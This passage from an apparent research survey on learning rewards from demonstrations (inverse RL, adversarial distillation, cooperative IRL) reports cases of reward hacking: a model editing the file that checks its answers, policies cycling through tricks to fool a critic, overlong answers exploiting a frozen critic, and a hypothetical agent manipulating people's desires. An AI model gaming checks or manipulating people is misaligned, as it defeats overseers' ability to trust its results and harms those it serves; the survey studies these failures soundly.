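| Student | Judge | SFT | GAD | GAD with older samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
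| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD keeps its advantage over SFT, but the margin ranges from 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the judge and the student. No student came close to imitating the teacher perfectly. In one run of ordinary GAD, the critic still identified the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average.

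### A critic that reasons

Cai and colleagues wanted to train reasoning using only expert answers. Because the probability of an answer is intractable, they use the maximum-entropy gradient and estimate its second term from the model's own answers. In their method, RARO, one language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic is given the policy's answer and the expert's, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie in the mathematics tasks, and the policy receives 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

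The table compares RARO with SFT on the same data. "Expert against own answers" means three rounds of DPO, pairing each expert answer with one of the model's, much as SPIN does. The verifier is a program that checks the final answer. For poetry, the table shows how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the published one.

| Task and model size | SFT | Expert against own answers | RARO | Training with a verifier |
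|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers), 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (general mathematics), 7B | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | none exists |

These margins are much larger than those for chat, but part of the gain comes from reasoning, since SFT trained the model to give the answer directly. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 40.9% with 512, no better than SFT, and outperformed it only at higher limits.

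The mathematics results also depend on the critic's input. The expert answers in DeepMath are the correct final answers, without working, so a critic given one can do much of a verifier's job by checking whether the model's answer matches it. Poetry is a better test of learning without a verifier, although the result depends on GPT-5's judgment.

### Style and correctness

For text, a classifier can often most easily tell demonstrations from model outputs by their style. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested this on bug fixing, where they could measure style and correctness separately, using 22,000 faulty programs with human corrections. People usually change only a few tokens, whereas a model trained only to pass the tests tends to rewrite the whole program. A model trained only against the classifier learned to make small edits, but its corrections were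 no more likely to work.

Damani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations show edit style directly and correctness only implicitly. The classifier's reward did not improve accuracy, as it would have if the classifier had learned to recognise correct programs. They therefore set the reward to the classifier's output, D, if the program passes its tests and to zero otherwise. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones.

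RARO's critic did improve accuracy, probably because its task was different. It reasons before it decides, and it compares two answers that are short and have little style to judge. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, the accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with SFT.

Longer texts give the classifier more shortcuts. When Damani and colleagues gave their classifier whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training. When another model first summarised each story's plot, style and tone and the classifier saw only the summary, training was steadier and the stories did better with the judge.

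GAD may have a related problem. On the main test set, the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens, and those of the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 322 before training, 319 after SFT and 439 after GAD. The answers of all five students became longer after GAD and moved further from the teacher's length. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so some of the higher scores may reflect length. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation.

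Sensitivity to style can also be useful. In another of Damani and colleagues' tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. Training on the flawed check alone taught it to cheat, and penalising it for moving away from the SFT model left the cheating rate above 96%. When the reward included the classifier's score, the rate was about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

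The classifier can discourage cheating even when 10% of the demonstrations contain it. If the model cheats 90% of the time, the best classifier output D is 0.1 for cheating and 0.9 for honest work, so an honest solution receives nine times the reward. This protection requires most demonstrators to be honest, and it weakens as the model's cheating rate approaches theirs.

### Using the critic after training

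Most of these methods keep the trained model and do not use the reward afterwards, as in GAIL. SPIN's reward compares two successive versions of the model, so it shrinks towards zero as training converges. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured their reward but did not train another model on it.

Cai and colleagues reused their critic to choose among several answers to the same question. They ran a knockout tournament in which the critic judged each pair of answers four times. With 16 answers per question, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest model and from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest. They also cite earlier work by Sun and van der Schaar, in which a classifier trained on demonstrations successfully picked the best of several answers.

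Picking from a few answers is a mild test of the critic, because every candidate comes from a model whose answers it was trained on. Training the policy against the critic is much more likely to expose its mistakes. When Cai and colleagues trained the critic only on current answers, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. They prevented this by drawing half of the critic's examples from all earlier answers. Even then, the critic's preferences differed greatly between stages of training, and the researchers could not extract a stable set of criteria from its written explanations.

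Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by training a policy on a frozen reward, and Ye and colleagues came closest to repeating that test. They trained a critic to distinguish the teacher's answers from those of a fixed student, then froze the critic and used it as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. The critic's training data had probably included few answers that long, and the frozen critic could not be updated to score them lower. When the critic was updated throughout, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

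## From recovered reward to what an agent should want

Ye and colleagues' frozen critic could distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, but it was a poor objective for the student. Any reward learned from demonstrations may likewise account for everything an expert did and still not be something the expert would want a machine to pursue. This matters most to researchers who hope machines can learn human values by observing people, a proposal Steinhardt and Evans associate mainly with Stuart Russell.

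### Pursuing a reward or copying a policy

Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A list of a driver's costs for a few kinds of road is shorter than a list of instructions for every junction, and it still applies on roads that no demonstration covers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward lets an agent outperform the people it learned from, and that people can interpret the reward. For example, someone could spot an absurd entry in the list of road costs. A reward is harder to interpret when it is a large neural network, as Cai and colleagues found with their critic.

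The argument for copying the expert is that the resulting policy contains no score for an agent to push to extremes. Its mistakes are mostly the expert's own, which people already know how to handle. If a learned reward overrates a situation the expert never entered, a planner maximizing that reward will tend to steer toward it. A copied policy isn't optimized to reach that situation, though compounding errors may still take it there.

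Copying also limits what the agent can achieve. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets an agent imitate that person but not outperform them. Imitation is enough for a self-driving taxi that only has to drive as well as a good human driver. But a machine that has to make better decisions than any available expert needs some account of what the expert was trying to do.

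### The driver on the slow road

Suppose a driver always takes a coastal road to the airport, although an inland road is ten minutes faster. With no inland journeys in the data, maximum likelihood raises the inland road's cost without limit unless a regulariser stops it. Even if one journey in 100 were inland, the fitted cost of the inland road would be higher by log 99 ≈ 4.6. If the driver's other trips show that a minute of delay costs 0.1, the coastal road must have a hidden benefit worth 5.6, enough to justify 56 minutes of delay.

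The recordings contain no reason for the choice. At least four would fit:

| Reason for taking the coastal road | What a new taxi should do |
|---|---|
| Passengers enjoy the view | Take the coastal road |
| The driver learned this route years ago and never tried another | Take the inland road |
| The driver believes that the inland road still has a toll, which the city has abolished | Take the inland road |
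| The driver's taxi is too tall for a bridge on the inland road | Take the inland road if it fits under the bridge |

All four drivers produce the same demonstrations and therefore the same energy. Low energy means that the driver is likely to make a journey, but the first driver is the only one for whom it also measures how good the journey is. An agent trained on the energy would treat the other three as if they loved the coast too.

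Steinhardt and Evans describe the last two errors. If we wrongly believe that a person can take some action, we may infer that they strongly value not taking it. If we overestimate what a person knows, we misread their failures. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge would infer that they wanted a walk.

Better recordings would help with some of these cases, for example by including the taxi's height in the state. But the abolished toll exists only in the driver's beliefs, which a camera can't record.

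### Goals and irrationality

To show how far this problem extends, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and limits. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) is the observed policy. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner makes the pair fit, because p can ignore R and output the observed policy.

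These pairs all fit the same person equally well:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| The person's real planner | The person's real reward |
| The real planner with the sign of its input reversed | The real reward with its sign reversed |
| Outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
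| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

The three-route example gives a simple case of the second row. In the usual model, routes A, B and C have costs of 0, 0.69 and 1.79, and the expert prefers lower costs. The route frequencies are exactly the same if the costs are 0, −0.69 and −1.79 and the expert prefers higher costs.

With a rational expert, observing behaviour in several environments can remove most of the ambiguity in the reward. If the expert may be irrational, this need not help, because the planner can be wrong about the new environments too. Whatever policy the agent adopts, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

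When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table need only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the real one. We therefore cannot use a preference for short programs to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

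The real pair is probably longer than the last three, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need thousands of such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the real pair is longer as a conjecture, but the reversed reward is enough to make their main point without it.

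The result applies to a learner whose only assumption about planners is that simple ones are more likely. Every method in the earlier sections assumes much more. Maximum-entropy IRL fixes the planner as a noisy maximiser, which rules out the reversed reward, and also the zero reward unless the person acts at random. The theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary and that behaviour alone cannot justify it, but it does not show that the usual assumption is a bad one. It also does not count against copying, because Armstrong and Mindermann start from a learner that already knows the policy perfectly.

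### Which choices were mistakes

Christiano reached a similar conclusion by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem*, because it removes limits on data and computation, but considers it unsolved. To do better than the person, the learner must know which parts of the person's behaviour to discard, and that requires a model of the person's mistakes.

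The three routes show how much depends on this model. Suppose a learner knows the driver's frequencies and costs exactly, and its taxi always takes A. If the driver's journeys on B and C were slips, the taxi would do better than the driver by 0.39 per journey. If, as in the economists' model, the driver had a good but unseen reason for each of those journeys, the taxi would do worse by 0.51 per journey.

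Ordinary machine learning cannot choose between the two models by testing their predictions, because the predictions are identical. Christiano doubts that a model of human error is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He adds that the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but worries about tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

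Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which random noise is clearly the wrong error model. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that costs her 1 in effort. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, but Alice puts it off until the last. After six days, a model that assumes people are optimal apart from random errors assigns a very high probability to her valuing the result at less than 1. When she finally does the work, the model attributes the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A second model, which allows for *hyperbolic discounting* (giving too much weight to the immediate present), never assigns a high probability to her valuing the result at less than 1.

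Longer plans make the problem worse. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal that makes two small errors predicts only 98 correctly. Maximum likelihood and the classifier methods reward accurate prediction, so they would select the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a correct account of the goal should predict the details of the work better. They reply that language models based on grammatical trees, which linguistic theory favours, predicted text worse than models that treated it as a sequence of words.

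### How wrong the model of the expert can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model degrade the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors three common models are robust to. In the first, the expert always acts optimally. The second is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ\*(s,a)), where Q\* is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The third is the maximum-causal-entropy model, which replaces Q\* with the soft Q-function.

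| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes tries every action and most often picks the best | A wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three, but its condition, that the demonstrator picks the best option most often, is easy to violate. The driver who avoids an abolished toll violates it, and so does Alice when she chooses which day to work. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate γ or wrong transition probabilities.

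In these results, a reward is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when their rankings are opposite. Two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in γ or in the transition probabilities can put the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one.

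Potential shaping explains the result for γ. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward is certain to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the planner uses the same γ. If the algorithm assumes 0.89 and the right value is 0.9, then −0.01Φ(s′) is left over at every step. With a potential of 1,000 at the airport, this adds a false penalty of 10 for each arrival there. An algorithm that favors small rewards would rarely produce such a large potential, but the demonstrations don't rule it out.

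They also proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can have almost opposite rewards. For example, one driver might take route A on 50.1% of days and another on 49.9%. Here the distance exaggerates the harm, because both drivers are nearly indifferent and would lose very little by taking the wrong route. The result for γ is more worrying, since the false penalty can be much larger than the person's real preferences.

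Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too have a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model but whose real reward is far from the inferred one. However, that person deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen in practice. Their positive result is the bound

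𝔼[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · 𝔼[KL(real policy ‖ assumed policy)]

where θ̃ holds the inferred reward parameters, θ\* the true ones, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the model of the person therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption. But small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in their experiments, which used simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, as well as recordings of real people.

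Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have opposite rankings even when the ordinary distance between their parameters is small, and that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward. The second objection explains much of the disagreement. Errors in γ are so damaging because an algorithm is free to add a large shaping term, and it loses that freedom if only one reward fits. Better models of people should therefore improve the reward when strong outside knowledge limits the candidates, but this improvement isn't guaranteed without such knowledge.

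### Assumptions and evidence that could help

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which state what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They observe that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. One such assumption might be that taxi drivers do not value delay for its own sake. It would then be more plausible that a driver on a slow road has a false belief about a toll than that he loves slow roads. Someone still has to choose the assumptions, which is difficult because judgements of rationality differ between cultures and a person's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

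The process that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, and her decision fits both. If we could see that her decision procedure uses the odds from the cards and not Bob's manner, we would know that she wants the money. This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a short program.

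The traces people leave are also evidence of what they want. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a robot that finds an intact vase in a room where someone has been living. A vase stays intact only if people take care around it, so the person probably wants it unbroken. Dust settles without any effort, so a dusty vase is little evidence of whether the person likes dust.

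One can also model the biases themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward or can check whether an algorithm has inferred it correctly. They measured how much probability the algorithm gave to the true reward in random problems with ten states and 64 candidate rewards.

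When the algorithm treated a biased person as noisily rational, the result could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess. When it used the right model, seven of the eight biases could make the person more informative than a perfectly rational one. In one driving example, a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, and this mistake reveals the preference. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength still gave better results than assuming noisy rationality.

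*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. The method can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it, as the closed café example requires.

Together these replies make a good case that learned rewards can be useful where researchers know the main biases. They do not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because each relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. Chan and colleagues' results also suggest that a wrong assumption can leave the learner worse off than it would be with no data.

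### Serving a reward without acquiring it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a robot that infers a person's reward exactly should not adopt it as its own. If the robot infers from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it should want the person to get coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and it gets better at this as it watches the human act. Ordinary IRL is a special case in which the human acts as if alone and the robot infers θ afterwards.

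Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this special case is not always the best way to cooperate. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The table shows what happens if θ is 0.49, which makes staples slightly more valuable.

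| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. The robot would infer only that θ is below 0.5, take the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples. The human can instead make one of each, which gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that the two items are about equally valuable and gains 4.1 from its work. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), while an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

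In this example, teaching raises the expected total over all values of θ only from 69.0 to 69.3, because it changes the outcome in just 11% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards and a simulated human. The expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration also visited other good places. With 3 or 10 reward features, teaching reduced the robot's losses and brought its estimate closer to the true reward.

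The robot in that test used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, so a learner can benefit from teaching even if it doesn't assume the human is teaching. The robot did best when it assumed the human acted somewhat randomly. When it assumed perfect behaviour, many rewards predicted the same route, so it could not tell those rewards apart. It learned nothing if it assumed the human acted purely at random.

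A person who knows that a machine is learning from them therefore has a reason to behave differently from an expert at work, which is another way the usual model of demonstrations can be wrong. Cooperative IRL avoids the mistake of copying someone's desires, but it assumes that the human knows θ, and the robot still needs an accurate model of how θ leads to behaviour. If a driver takes the coastal road for some other reason and the robot infers that they love the sea, it will act on a preference the driver does not have.

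### Optimising harder than the expert did

An error in a learned reward may do little harm while the agent behaves much like the expert, but the harm grows as the agent searches more widely for high scores. Suppose the expert carries out a harmful plan once in 1,000 journeys, by accident, and the learned reward overrates it by 5. An agent maximises this reward minus β times its KL divergence from the expert, which is the objective behind direct preference optimisation. For simplicity, let all other plans have equal rewards.

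| Penalty β on departing from the expert | How often the agent chooses the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| Very large (a copy of the expert) | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

Copying and maximising are thus two ends of one scale. The penalty discourages rare plans whether their high reward is an error or a real improvement. If the rare plan really were better by 5, an agent with β = 5 would still choose it only 0.27% of the time.

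Ye and colleagues' student model exploited an error in its reward by producing answers far longer than the teacher's. The shipping policies also exploited errors in their reward when they stayed in high-reward Arctic waters. Optimising a reward less heavily can be harmless or even useful, as when Cai and colleagues used their critic only to choose among finished answers.

Hand-written rewards can have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. Demonstrations can help in such cases. For example, Damani and colleagues' classifier discouraged cheating on a flawed test.

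That classifier was safer than a frozen critic because it kept learning from the model's latest attempts and lowered the score of anything that looked unlike the demonstrations. Both features also hold the model close to what people already do. They are a sensible safeguard when the aim is to match human work, but they would penalise a better solution that looked different from the human ones.

### Keeping several rewards in play

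An agent can also avoid committing to one reward. Suppose a robot taxi has never seen anyone drive through a pedestrian zone. It assigns a 90% probability that drivers avoid the zone out of habit, in which case the shortcut through it is worth 5, and a 10% probability that driving there is dangerous, in which case it is worth −100. Staying out is worth 0, and asking a person reduces the reward by 1.

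If the taxi used only the most likely reward, it would drive through the zone, with an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. If it used the average of the two rewards, it would account for its uncertainty and stay out. Asking first would be better still, because the taxi would then use the shortcut only when that was safe and earn 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 on average.

The second benefit disappears when the taxi can no longer learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, once their robot acts alone and receives no further evidence, its best policy is to maximise the average reward under its beliefs. Such an agent can exploit errors in that average, just as it can exploit errors in a single learned reward.

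The protection also depends on the taxi's beliefs being reasonable. If a poor model of drivers led the taxi to put the chance of danger at 0.1%, driving through would have an expected value of 4.9 and asking 4.0, so the taxi would not ask. Misspecified models can produce such false confidence, as happened with Alice's six days of delay.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further danger, that an agent may do harm because it is uncertain about the reward. Suppose an agent could manipulate people into wanting something that is very easy to provide. It assigns 99% probability to a reward based on what they wanted before, and 1% to a reward that counts the new desires as genuine. Leaving people alone is worth 10 under either reward. Manipulating them is worth 9.5 under the first and 100 under the second, so its expected value is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4, and the agent manipulates them.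 Asking the people afterwards would not reveal the mistake, because by then they would approve. To prevent this, the designers would have to give the second reward a much lower probability from the start, which is also a normative assumption.
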